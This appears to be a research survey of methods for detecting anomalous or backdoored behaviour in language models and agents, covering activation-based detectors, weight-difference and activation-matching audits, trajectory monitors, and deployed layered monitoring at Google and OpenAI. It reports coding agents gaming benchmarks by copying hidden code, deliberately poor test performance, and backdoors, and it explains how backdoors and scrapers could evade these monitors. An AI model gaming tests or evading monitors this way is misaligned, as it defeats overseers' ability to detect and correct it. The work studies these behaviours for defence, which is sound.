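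The test was flawed because every trusted prompt contained the name Alice, so a detector could score perfectly by reacting to any other name. The group made a harder version with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted prompts used four of the Alice-like names, and the test prompts used the other twelve along with twelve Bob-like names. The original method did significantly worse on this version, so some of the early success had evidently come from reacting to the name rather than to the way the model reached its answer.

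### Features, scores and batches

EleutherAI then tried many other detectors on Mistral 7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters. The main features were these:

- Activations, taken directly from the model's layers.
- Attribution, an estimate of how the final answer would change if one replaced the output of one of the model's components with its average. This is closer to a reason, because it measures which components the answer depends on.
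- Probe shift, an estimate of how such a replacement would affect a probe that predicts the answer.
- A "misconception" probe, trained on automatically generated true statements and common misconceptions.
- Rephrasing, which measures how far the answer moves when the prompt repeats the question and suggests "no".

The group turned features into a score using the Mahalanobis distance, isolation forests and the local outlier factor, which compares how densely packed the data is around a point with how densely packed it is around the point's neighbours. In the online setting, the detector had only trusted data and had to judge each new answer as it came. In the offline setting, it also had the whole batch of test answers, without labels showing which were Bob's.

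The best online detector applied the Mahalanobis distance to plain activations and reached an average AUROC of 0.87. Attribution and probe shift reached about 0.85, the misconception probe 0.64, and rephrasing 0.51, about the same as guessing. The best offline detector, which also used activations, reached 0.94. It gives extra weight to the direction in which the test batch varies most compared with the trusted data.

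Attribution gave no consistent gain, although it helped greatly on one dataset. On the questions about contradictory sentences, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.91 with attribution and 0.57 with activations. Merging the two sets of features lowered this to 0.47. Averaging the two scores instead kept it at 0.91 on this dataset, but did slightly worse than activations alone across all datasets.

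The offline result also needs caution, because Bob's answers were common in the test batch and all followed one rule, so they shifted the whole batch in one direction. EleutherAI pointed out that the advantage might disappear if every anomaly were of a new type. It might also disappear if anomalies were rare. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) looked for the main directions of variation in the activations of a model with a backdoor. These directions separated triggered from ordinary prompts when the data contained 313 triggered prompts, but not when it contained only 10. An operator waiting for the first harmful session is closer to the online setting, so the online figure of 0.87 is more relevant.

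### The same quirks in another model

EleutherAI had held out a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, to check the results of these experiments. On Llama, the detectors worked about as well as before on arithmetic but much worse on nearly everything else. The table gives the average AUROC across detectors and the AUROC of the best detector for some of the datasets.

| Questions | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
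|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemispheres | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Contradictions | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

The "best" columns flatter the method, because nobody can pick the best detector without knowing which answers were Bob's.

Part of the drop occurred because Llama had not properly learned to answer differently for Bob on the questions about hemispheres and contradictions, so there was little to detect. But the detectors also did poorly on the questions about populations and sentiment, where Llama had learned to do so. EleutherAI concluded that a model can develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance that these methods don't reliably detect.

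The distance between the two groups' average activations explained the results better. For each layer, EleutherAI calculated

S = |μ_Alice − μ_Bob|² / total variance of the activations.

No detector did well where S was below 0.01, and few did badly where it was above 0.1. Normal variation in other dimensions can hide a small shift, as with the 100 irrelevant features described earlier. Suppose the activations are 4,096 independent numbers, each with a variance of 1, and the detector measures their squared distance from the average. Normal answers then score 4,096 on average, with a standard deviation of about 91. With S = 0.01, Bob's answers average only 41 higher, which gives an AUROC of about 0.63. With S = 0.1, they average 410 higher, which gives an AUROC above 0.99.

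An operator can't calculate S in advance because it requires examples of Bob, and the model's outputs don't predict it well. The distance between Alice's and Bob's answers in the output explained only 9% of the variation in S, so an obvious change in a model's answers may barely affect its average activations.

In April 2025, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose brought the results together in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* and concluded that no detector was effective across all models and tasks. They thought the technique might be good enough for low-stakes uses, but wanted better detectors and better tests for high-stakes ones.

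They also found that most detectors based on activations make the same mistakes. Across datasets and layers, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor and 0.99 with that of a detector using a sparse autoencoder (a second network that redescribes activations as a small number of active features). Running several of these detectors together would therefore add little protection. The correlation with an attribution detector was only 0.60, but simply combining the two kinds of features did not improve the results.

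Two models are too few to show that more capable models are harder to monitor, and earlier work found the opposite trend. By its second progress report, EleutherAI had made this work a lower priority.

### Whether trusted examples explain an output

A method from 2026 comes closer to ARC's original idea and does not use distances between activations. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many slightly altered copies of a model by changing its weights at random around their trained values. For each copy, they measure how badly it predicts the known answers to a set of trusted examples, and how badly it predicts the original model's own answer to the new input. The score is the average correlation between the two:

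score(x) = average over trusted z of corr[loss(z; w), loss(x, ŷ; w)],

where w stands for the altered weights and ŷ for the original model's answer. A low score is a sign of an anomaly. For instance, if the changes that make a model worse at recognising aeroplanes also make it less sure that a new image shows an aeroplane, it probably uses the same mechanism for both. If the model's answer depends on a small checkerboard in the corner of the image, which is a backdoor trigger, the two losses will vary more independently.

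Keenan and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this. A backdoor has to leave the model's ordinary performance intact, or routine tests would reveal it. It should therefore depend mainly on weight changes that barely affect ordinary answers.

The method did well on planted backdoors. On a standard image-model benchmark with seven attacks and four datasets, its average effectiveness rating was 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. On language models, its AUROC was consistently above 0.98, even for models trained to disguise the backdoor in their activations. This is important because attackers can make harmful inputs produce activations that look normal.

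The theory assumes a hidden mechanism separate from the ordinary ones. But an agent that issues refunds to get customers to drop their complaints may be using the same skills as in any other session, in which case trusted examples would explain its behaviour quite well. The method also requires running each new input through every altered copy, which would be expensive for a company with a million sessions a day. Keenan and colleagues used backdoors because nobody can reliably obtain models that reason deceptively on their own. They offer only preliminary evidence on other anomalies, such as manipulated images.

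### Watching what fine-tuning changed

Many models are fine-tuned versions of a public base model, so Zhong and Raghunathan start by subtracting the base model's weights from the new ones. For a weight matrix W, the difference is ΔW = W_new − W_base. They then use singular value decomposition to break ΔW into directions ordered by how much each contributes to the change. They take the 20 strongest directions from each of two matrices per layer, on the theory that these correspond to the behaviour that fine-tuning added.

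The monitor measures how closely the activations at each token (a word or part of a word) line up with each direction. It records the lowest and highest values for each direction over a period of normal use, then flags any input that produces a value outside those ranges.

If the normal inputs are exchangeable, this rule's false-alarm rate has an upper bound. Along a given direction, the n-th input has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum and a 1/n chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n, which is 4.4% for 1,000 directions and 45,000 normal inputs. The measured rates were lower. Depending on the model, the monitor raised false alarms on 0.2% to 0.7% of chat conversations that it had not used to set its ranges, and on at most 0.4% of a set of exam questions.

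Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine ways of installing a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests. In eight of them, the weight-based monitor flagged 93% to 100% of the responses to triggered prompts. In the ninth it flagged 67%, probably because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the normal conversations. A monitor that measured the plain difference in activations between the two models was much less reliable. On five models with the same type of backdoor, it caught 97%, 96%, 12%, 52% and 20% of triggered prompts at a false alarm rate of 2%. The weight-based monitor caught at least 98% on all five.

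It did less well on models trained to "forget" a subject. It flagged 91% of the responses about Harry Potter and 95% about harmful content, but only 36% of those about hazardous biology and computer security.

The detection rate also depends on how researchers install the backdoor. In an earlier version of the work, the models that Zhong and Raghunathan trained themselves were somewhat incoherent, and the monitor flagged on average only 56% of responses for one type of trigger and 73% for another. After they rebuilt the training data and retrained the models, the same monitor flagged 100% and 93%. An operator has no such control over how an unwanted behaviour gets into a model.

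The method also requires the weights of both models and covers only what fine-tuning changed. An attacker who knows about it could rearrange the model's internal dimensions so that the subtraction is no longer meaningful, though Zhong and Raghunathan think this would be easy to notice. In its monitoring mode, the method widens the normal range after every alarm, so a second use of the same trigger may not raise one. This is reasonable only if the operator investigates the first alarm.

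The same paper gives a rare example of a behaviour that nobody had planted for the experiment. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public models and read those that produced the most extreme values in each direction. For Qwen 2.5 7B, an unusual number of directions related to emoji. They then gave the models 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, and Qwen included an emoji in 50% of its responses, compared with 26% and 6% for the other two. As far as they knew, nobody had documented this harmless habit before, and they found it without first describing what to look for.

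### Comparing a suspect with a matched copy

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compare a suspect model with a public one they assume is clean. They train the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary user prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to contain a hidden behaviour's trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect except when the trigger is present. The novelty score of a new prompt is the remaining difference between the two models' activations on it.

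The researchers tested twelve suspects on the same 518 groups of ten prompts. A language model wrote the groups without being told about any backdoor, although the researchers asked for a few on subjects close to the triggers. They also scored prompts that contained each trigger, and near misses that resembled the trigger but should not set off the behaviour. The table gives each result as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average benign prompt. A z-score of 1.645 marks the top 5%.

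| Hidden behaviour | Prompts with the trigger | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors (eight models) | 6.98 to 205.10 | 0.47 to 33.22 |
| Deliberately poor test performance | 26.25 | 3.35 |
| Cheating on coding tasks | 22.45 | 8.59 |
| Political censorship, Qwen2.5 | 5.01 | −0.25 |
| Political censorship, DeepSeek | 0.85 | −0.27 |

The planted backdoors produce very strong signals. Censorship of topics sensitive in China, the only behaviour in the table that researchers had not installed for testing, produces a modest signal in one model and almost none in the other. In DeepSeek, neither of the two relevant groups ranked in the top ten of the 518. The comparison also can't show that anybody intended the censorship, because other effects of training could produce the same difference. These two models are probably the best guide to how the method would perform on behaviour that researchers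 did not install, but two models are very little evidence.

Computing the scores for prompts with the trigger also requires knowing the trigger, which an auditor doesn't know and has to find through related prompts. This works for a backdoor that responds to people who are obsessed with Harry Potter. A group of prompts about Harry Potter had a z-score of 6.06, and a group about obsession with other fictional worlds had 2.74. A backdoor that responds to a random string of characters has no related prompts, and Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect their method to find its trigger.

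A cut-off at the top 5% selects about 26 of 518 groups whether or not the model has a hidden behaviour, so the false alarm rate is easy to misread. Someone who audits a model once can read that many groups, but the same rate would be far too high for live traffic.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to evade their own method by training the Harry Potter backdoor to keep its activations close to those of the clean model. They conclude that the attacker can't suppress the signal without weakening the backdoor. This is true, but an attacker may accept a weaker backdoor, since one that works about half the time could still do a lot of damage. In one version, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, while the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, just below the top 5%.

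### The first occurrence of an unknown behaviour

Planting a behaviour lets researchers calculate recall, because they know the right answer. But a rule such as "answer differently when the name is Bob" is simple and applies in the same way every time. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that backdoors made for a study may be easier to find than behaviour that emerges naturally, and the results for city populations on Llama show that these detectors can miss even a planted quirk.

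The AUROC figures also don't establish where to set the threshold. Mallen and colleagues say they reported AUROC to avoid choosing a threshold arbitrarily, and that choosing one may be hard for a detector fitted only to easy questions. Suppose the trusted easy questions score between 8 and 12, Alice's hard questions between 14 and 16, and Bob's hard questions between 20 and 25. The AUROC on hard questions is a perfect 1, and a threshold of 18 would separate Alice's from Bob's. But the operator has only the trusted data to set the threshold from, and a threshold of 12, the highest trusted score, would flag all the hard questions, both Alice's and Bob's.

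When EleutherAI plotted Mistral's activations for questions about populations, Alice's easy and hard answers were visibly separated along one of the main directions of variation. Conformal p-values require exchangeability, which therefore failed in an experiment designed to imitate real supervision.

Zhong and Raghunathan do fix their rule in advance, which makes their false alarm rates the most useful ones for an operator. At a false alarm rate of 0.7%, the company with a million sessions a day, ten of them harmful, would still have a precision of at most 0.14%. Their detector might be worth having as a first step before a slower review, provided the harm comes from something fine-tuning added.

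ARC had suggested a more natural test from the start, using models that produce the same output by two routes without anyone training them to. For example, a model writing a story may have a character give a wrong answer because the model lacks the right one, or because it represents the character as ignorant. ARC also proposed that in backdoor tests the defender should commit to a detector before the attacker chooses how to install the backdoor. This would prevent anyone from picking the best layer or the best score after seeing the results.

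## Experiments with detectors that read outputs and actions

Operators who can't access a model's activations can still record its outputs and actions. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested whether such records are enough to detect an abrupt change for the worse. The agents were small neural networks that learned by trial and error to earn a reward in simulations of road traffic, an epidemic, blood glucose control and an Atari game.

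### Comparison with a trusted policy

Pan and colleagues gave the agents nine rewards that only approximated the true aim. In one traffic simulation, the aim was short commutes, but the agents were rewarded for average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge a car smoothly onto the highway, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp. The cars on the highway, which outnumbered those on the ramp, then never had to slow down, so average speed rose even though the passengers on the ramp were stuck. Performance on the true aim fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of these the behaviour changed abruptly as the networks grew.

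Extrapolating from the smaller agents would not have predicted these changes, so Pan and colleagues proposed a detection task called Polynomaly. The detector receives a trusted policy (a policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions) that people have checked and found acceptable. It must decide whether another policy is problematic, without access to the true aim.

The baseline detectors run the unknown agent and, at regular intervals, compare the probabilities it gives to its possible actions with those the trusted policy would give in the same situation. They measure the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance, both of which are zero for identical distributions. The novelty score is the average or the range of these differences over the run. The table gives the AUROC of three such detectors.

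| Simulation and flaw in the reward | Problematic policies | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, aims wrongly weighted | 7 of 10 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Merging, speed measured only near the ramp | 9 of 16 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Merging, speed instead of commute time | 7 of 23 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Bottleneck, aims wrongly weighted | 9 of 12 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
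| Epidemic, political cost ignored | 6 of 13 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

Every detector performed close to chance on at least one task, and nothing in the trusted policy indicates which detector to use. The samples are also small. The bottleneck task has nine problematic and three acceptable policies, so ranking just one of the 27 pairs differently changes AUROC by almost 0.04.

Pan and colleagues also report F1, a common measure that combines precision P and recall R:

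F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high, but it can mislead when anomalies are common. In the first row of the table, all three detectors had a best F1 of 0.82. Flagging all ten policies would also give an F1 of 0.82, with a precision of 0.7 and a recall of 1.

Researchers have since tested similar ideas on language-model agents. Some train a detector on normal trajectories and use it to judge one run at a time, while others compare the outputs of two models or several groups of agents.

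### Three designs for judging a trajectory

Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, tried three detector designs in turn. The normal data came from two collections, one of plain-English lists of steps from fields such as banking and telecoms, and one of structured sequences of tool calls. To make anomalies, Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three steps that did not belong. For example, one telecoms task was to check roaming charges, add international calling, upgrade a phone and move a landline. GPT-5 added steps to search for new apps and check for tower maintenance.

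In the first design, Advani embedded each step, averaged the embeddings and fed the average to standard outlier detectors. An autoencoder reached an F1 of 0.69, a one-class classifier 0.55 and an isolation forest 0.53. About 46% of the test trajectories were anomalous, so flagging every trajectory would have given an F1 of about 0.63, better than two of the three detectors. According to Advani, the detectors did poorly because averaging dilutes the unusual steps. The same problem hides a single high-scoring step in a long session.

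The second design compares the trajectory with its task. Advani retrained the embedding model so that a task and its own trajectory would get similar embeddings, and treated low similarity as a sign of an anomaly. F1 rose to about 0.82, but training on one format transferred badly to the other. The design also didn't account for the order of the steps.

The third design, Trajectory Guard itself, adds a recurrent network, which reads the steps in order and compresses them into 128 numbers. A second network turns the task into 128 numbers as well. Training minimises the sum

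L = L_contrastive + 0.5 · L_reconstruction.

The contrastive term is small when a task's numbers are closer to those of its own trajectory than to those of others. The reconstruction term is small when a decoder can rebuild the steps from their compressed version. On validation data, the model reached an F1 of 0.82 when trained with the contrastive term alone, 0.75 with the reconstruction term alone, and 0.92 with both. On the test data, the full model reached 0.88 for plain-English steps and 0.94 for tool calls.

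The networks learned only from normal trajectories, as a novelty detector does. But Advani chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on validation data containing anomalies written by GPT-5. An operator watching for unforeseen behaviour has no such data. Advani acknowledges that relying on anomalies from a language model risks circularity.

On two outside datasets, Trajectory Guard caught 86% of 3,802 anomalous trajectories from a security benchmark and 92% of 184 failure logs from multi-agent systems. These results are only a partial check because neither dataset contains normal trajectories, so a detector that flagged everything would have caught 100%. On the synthetic data, precision and recall imply a false alarm rate of about 5%.

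The detector's F1 fell from 0.96 on trajectories of two to five steps to 0.87 on those of eleven or more. The model summarises each trajectory in 128 numbers, which is too few for a long run, so it reconstructs even normal long runs badly. This is a serious limitation for agents that work for hours.

Trajectory Guard's main advantage is speed. It took 32 milliseconds per trajectory, while Gemini Flash 1.5, used as a reviewing model, took about 600. Gemini's F1 on the synthetic data was slightly higher, at 0.95 compared with 0.92 for Trajectory Guard.

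### Training on labelled anomalies

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, created anomalies from successful trajectories in mathematics, reasoning, coding, web navigation and the control of simulated robots, after removing those with faulty reasoning. They introduced an error at a chosen step and had a language model write the rest of the trajectory as if the error had happened. The later steps therefore follow from the mistake, which makes it less conspicuous than a step inserted into an otherwise normal plan.

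The errors are of three types:

- Task failure, where the agent reasons wrongly or uses the wrong tool.
- Inefficiency, where it completes the task but goes in circles or takes useless detours.
- Unwarranted continuation, where it carries on although the task is impossible or already finished.

Pairing each anomalous trajectory with its original gave 63,484 trajectories, half of them anomalous. People who checked a sample of 500 agreed with 96.2% of the labels for error type and 94.5% of the labels for error location.

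Four general-purpose models did poorly without further training. The best, Qwen3-4B, had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 for normal and for anomalous trajectories) of 70.4%. None of the four found the step with the error and identified what was wrong in more than about 9% of cases. All four had only four to eight billion parameters, so this is weak evidence about larger models. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on the labelled anomalies raised macro-F1 to 81.8% and correct localisation to 53.8%.

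The labels also make the detector a weaker test of novelty. A model trained on thousands of loops and wrong tool calls is a known-category monitor, and its score on more of them is little evidence of whether it would detect behaviour that nobody has described.

Liu and colleagues tested their approach on an unfamiliar domain by leaving the robot tasks out of the training data. Macro-F1 on those tasks was 83.1%, almost the same as the 83.8% of a model that had trained on them, although localisation was worse, at 38.3% compared with 52.5%. This is good evidence that the model can recognise the types of error it trained on in a new domain. Testing whether it can detect new types of error would have required leaving one of the three types out of the training data.

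*OpenClawBench* (2026) uses trajectories from real agent runs, but its detector has the same limitation. The detector labels each trajectory as normal or as one of five kinds of anomaly, so it has no label for any other kind.

### Missing steps

Inserted steps and loops appear in the log, where a detector can find them, but when an agent omits a step, such as checking a customer's identity before issuing a refund, the log contains only ordinary steps. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) points out that omissions barely change the shape of a run. The study's detector compares each step with a reference built only from successful runs, so building the reference requires no labelled failures.

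Reviewing models also have trouble detecting when an agent only appears to have succeeded. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* cites a study of these false successes in which researchers tested five reviewing models with five prompting strategies, and no combination had an AUROC above 0.65. Gemini's F1 of 0.95 on GPT-5's inserted steps is a different measure on different data, but the contrast suggests that results depend heavily on the kind of anomaly.

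The log may also be incomplete. If an agent writes a helper script and runs it, the trajectory may record only that the script ran, not what it did. *AgentSpy* (2026) therefore observes execution from outside the agent's process, which captures such actions whether the omission was deliberate or accidental.

### Auditing a model's whole output distribution

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of whether a model still behaves as it did when it was approved. The test doesn't judge individual sessions, and it requires only the ability to send prompts and read answers. The auditor sends the same prompts to the approved model and the current one, and scores each answer from 0 to 1 for a chosen behaviour, such as toxicity.

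The test keeps a running total of evidence, like the sequential tests described earlier. Each prompt multiplies the total by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε,

where b and b′ are the scores of the approved and the current model's answers, and ε is the tolerance. The function φ is a small neural network that has learned from earlier prompts to give the two models' scores different values. For a false alarm probability of at most 5%, the auditor raises an alarm when the total reaches 20.

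Suppose φ(b) − φ(b′) is 0.05 on every prompt. With a tolerance of 0, each prompt multiplies the total by 1.05, and the total passes 20 after 62 prompts. With a tolerance of 0.0038, it takes 67 prompts. With a tolerance of 0.076, the total shrinks and the alarm never goes off. Real differences vary from prompt to prompt, so the test usually needs more prompts than in this example.

The tolerance is the auditor's decision about how much change is acceptable. It limits the distance between the two score distributions, which is the largest average difference that any network φ of the permitted kind could produce. Richter and colleagues set it by measuring familiar changes:

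| Tolerance | Change with the same distance | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0038 | Llama 3 with different sampling settings | Toxicity |
| 0.0072 | Llama 3 with worked examples added to the prompt | Translation quality |
| 0.076 | A version of Llama 3 trained to refuse less often | Toxicity |

The first value would suit a regulator who wants to allow only random variation, and the last would suit a developer who cares only about drastic changes. Each value depends on the behaviour and how it is scored, so an auditor can't simply reuse the toxicity value for another behaviour.

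To test the method, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three models to remove their safety training and saved ten versions of each. With a tolerance of 0 and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected the versions of Llama 3 closest to the original almost 80% of the time. It needed fewer prompts to detect versions that had changed more. The false alarm rate stayed below 5%. In a translation audit that compared Llama 3 with a much better translator, about 100 prompts were enough to detect the difference in nearly every run.

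In a toxicity audit of fine-tuned models, the most toxic model was one fine-tuned on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences. It was more toxic than the model trained to refuse less often. An audit can therefore reveal a side effect that nobody expected, provided the auditor measures the right behaviour. Richter and colleagues note that nobody yet has a good way of scoring some important behaviours, such as deception.

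This kind of audit can't replace a detector that flags single sessions. Suppose a new version of a model behaves differently on one prompt in 10,000. The values of φ lie between −1/2 and 1/2, so the difference on that prompt is less than 1 and the average over all prompts is less than 0.0001. This is far below the strictest tolerance in the table, so the new version should pass. Richter and colleagues say they did not design the test for isolated changes such as backdoors.

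### Finding behaviours that nobody has named

Other methods compare two sets of outputs and propose descriptions of the difference, so the auditor doesn't have to choose a behaviour in advance. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) give a language model about 20 pairs of answers to related prompts and ask what distinguishes the two models that wrote them. A second language model then tests the proposed description on new, unlabelled answers. The researchers keep only descriptions that pass a statistical test, using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with a false discovery rate of 5%.

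The researchers planted 36 personas, one at a time, by adding an instruction to a Gemini model's prompt, and searched for each with prompts about the other 35. They did this four times. In all 144 runs, at least one description matched the planted persona. On average, 65% of the sets of prompts led to a matching description. Most of the other sets also led to a description that passed the test, typically of a related but vaguer trait.

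This was a fairly easy test, because the instruction was present for every answer and Pope and colleagues had chosen personas that show clearly in text. Real modifications gave more mixed results. An average of 146 of 200 proposed descriptions passed for a Llama model trained on another model's reasoning, compared with 91 of 200 for a model whose stored facts researchers had edited. The descriptions that failed may have been spurious, or they may have described real differences too slight to confirm. A description that passes may still be unimportant, and Pope and colleagues present the method as an aid to auditors.

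Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested two methods on models with known hidden behaviours. In one method, a language model lists the differences between pairs of answers, and the software groups similar differences and summarises each group. The other uses a sparse autoencoder to find features that are active more often for one model's answers than for the other's. Both methods used answers to 1,000 prompts from real users.

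Both methods found one of the two planted behaviours, a tendency to give risky or harmful advice. The most direct description of this behaviour applied to only 3.4% of the test prompts, but picked out the right model every time. Both missed the other behaviour, an assumption that the user is a woman. They detected that the model gave shorter and less detailed answers, but this was only a side effect of the fine-tuning.

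Kempf and colleagues investigated the failure and found that the model had never stated its assumption in its answers to these prompts, so there was nothing in the text to find. They also warn that their evaluation can't show how many real differences the methods miss.

A later comparison of two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite revealed changes that nobody had planted or documented. The newer version used tables in 13.9% of its answers, up from 0.7%. This is harmless, but an operator whose software reads those answers would want to know about it.

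### An unplanted discovery in agent transcripts

The strongest example of finding unforeseen misbehaviour comes from Zhong and colleagues, whose tool compares the actions of several groups of agents. They applied it to Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code removed from a project. One cluster of actions was unusually common for MiniMax-M2.5. As in the SWE-bench case, the model was finding the original code in the project's history and copying it. After the benchmark's maintainers closed the loophole, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each.

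For every kind of action, the tool estimates how common it is in one group and subtracts its average frequency in the other groups. It then suggests an order in which a person should read the actions, starting with the most distinctive and spreading out to cover different kinds. Zhong and colleagues measured how many actions a reviewer would have to read before reaching a confirmed case of misbehaviour:

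| Order of reading | Commit0 | Impossible coding tasks | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group comparison | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Outlier detection with clusters | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

The outlier detector did worse even though Zhong and colleagues used the right answers to tune it. It looked for actions unlike those of the other groups but gave no extra weight to actions that one group repeated, so an isolated oddity could rank above a trick the model used many times.

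These counts assume that the reviewer is already looking at the right group. The method also depends on some models misbehaving more often than others. If all the models had copied the code equally often, the comparison would have shown no difference. The action also might not have formed a visible cluster if one agent had done it in a single run.

A discovery does not automatically improve other monitors. Adding examples of the discovered tricks to the reviewing models' instructions helped the weaker models, but it reduced GPT-5.4-mini's recall at a 5% false alarm rate from 86% to 58%, possibly because the examples made it focus too narrowly on those tricks.

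The same kind of search can find changes over time. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes instructions for a language model to summarise batches of transcripts from a training run and list behaviours that appear or strengthen as training continues.

### Planted errors at high rates

In most of these experiments, the researchers made the anomalies by inserting steps, fine-tuning a model or adding an instruction, so the test data contain only behaviour that a person or a language model had devised. The trajectory datasets consist mostly of task errors, such as irrelevant steps, loops and wrong tool arguments. An agent that competently pursues a goal nobody gave it could make none of these errors.

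Anomalies are also much more common in the experiments than an operator should expect in use.

| Experiment | Share of anomalous cases |
|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 30% to 75% of policies, depending on the task |
| Advani | About 46% of synthetic test trajectories, all of the outside ones |
| Liu and colleagues | 50% of trajectories |
| *OpenClawBench* | About a third of training trajectories |
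| Zhong and colleagues | 1.1% of actions on the impossible coding tasks |

F1 depends heavily on the share of trajectories that are anomalous. If only one trajectory in 1,000 were anomalous, and Advani's model kept the same recall and false alarm rate, its F1 would fall from 0.92 to about 0.04.

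## How novelty is monitored in deployed systems

Companies that monitor agents in commercial use face much lower base rates than these experiments did and have far more behaviour to check. The systems that Google and OpenAI have described therefore work in layers, starting with a check that takes little compute. Only some layers look for novelty. The rest monitor for known categories of behaviour, even in a product called "anomaly detection".

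Monitoring in layers can greatly reduce computing costs. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which check a model's output for policy violations. These added 23% to computing costs until Anthropic put a lightweight check in front of them and ran the expensive analysis only on the small share of traffic that the check flagged. The added cost then fell to about 1%.

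Google DeepMind has a similar design, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026). Both companies use activation probes as the first check for named kinds of misuse, such as chemical and biological weapons at Anthropic and cyberattacks at Google DeepMind. Neither company designed its system to catch unforeseen behaviour by the model itself.

### Google's Agent Anomaly Detection

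Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, in private preview since September 2026, includes a novelty detector. It monitors agents that customers build with Google's development kit and run on its Gemini Enterprise platform. According to Help Net Security's *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*, a lightweight first pass scans all traffic for statistical anomalies. A language model then reads the unusual sessions in depth. If a case needs a closer look, a third layer examines the individual tool calls and their parameters.

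In one example, a user asks an agent that can list a company's inventory to show 100 items at a time. The agent calls the same tool repeatedly, starting further down the list each time, until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. The calls may produce no errors and break no explicit policy. The first pass flags the session because the calls are so numerous and repetitive, and the language model then classifies the exchange as systematic scraping. The system reports this as resource exhaustion, with critical severity and a probability of 95%, and recommends limiting or blocking the tool for that user. The 95% is the system's own estimate for one illustrative session, so it doesn't show how often such findings are correct.

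The novelty detector helps here because no single call would have attracted attention. But an employee doing the annual stocktake could make the same calls. In the customer-service example, the session with 40 tool calls had the highest novelty score and was harmless. Google's language model has more information than a count of calls, but the exchange may not show whether this user is entitled to the whole catalogue. One recommended fix is an authorisation check on bulk access, which would remove the need to decide whether the session was unusual.

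A scraper might also evade the first pass by spreading its calls over many days. Suppose copying a 20,000-item catalogue takes 200 calls. If the user makes ten calls a day for 20 days, each session may look like ordinary browsing, in which case none of them reaches the language model.

Google named the categories for its findings in advance. The default detectors cover four risks from a list by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes rankings of common security risks:

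- tool misuse, including instructions that an attacker has hidden in content the agent reads
- abuse of identities and privileges
- cascading failures, such as endless loops and faults that spread
- rogue agents, which abandon their assigned role, bypass safeguards or depart from their instructions

Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* adds resource exhaustion, the category used for the inventory session. The session was therefore both a statistical outlier and an example of a problem Google had already anticipated. It is less clear what happens to an outlier that fits none of the categories. The "rogue" category is broad, but an agent can stay within its role and instructions and still do something that nobody foresaw.

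Google is also working on a way for customers to describe their own anomalies in plain language, combine these descriptions with fixed rules and test the result on past traffic. This would help the design firm protect its payroll database, but it would extend the known-category part of the system, because a customer who can describe an anomaly has already foreseen it. Another Google product, Agent Threat Detection, is also a known-category monitor. For example, it looks for connections to known malicious addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*.

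In Google's system, "all traffic" excludes agents for which the customer has not enabled monitoring and agents that the system does not discover because they fail its technical requirements. The system runs separately from the agent to avoid delaying it. A customer's application can block later tool calls once a finding exceeds chosen limits for severity and probability. That could stop a long scraping session, but it would be too late to prevent a single action such as sending a file to the wrong person.

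### OpenAI's review of its own coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitored the coding agents its own staff used. A language model read the agents' reasoning and tool calls, and people saw only the interactions that looked problematic. The system reviewed tens of millions of trajectories over five months, IT Brief UK reported. It raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts and none of the highest severity. That is at most about 1 moderate alert per 20,000 trajectories, compared with misbehaviour in 1.1% of actions in the experiment where it was rarest.

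A reviewing model of this kind is a known-category monitor, but a flexible one, because a language model can apply an instruction to cases its writer did not foresee.

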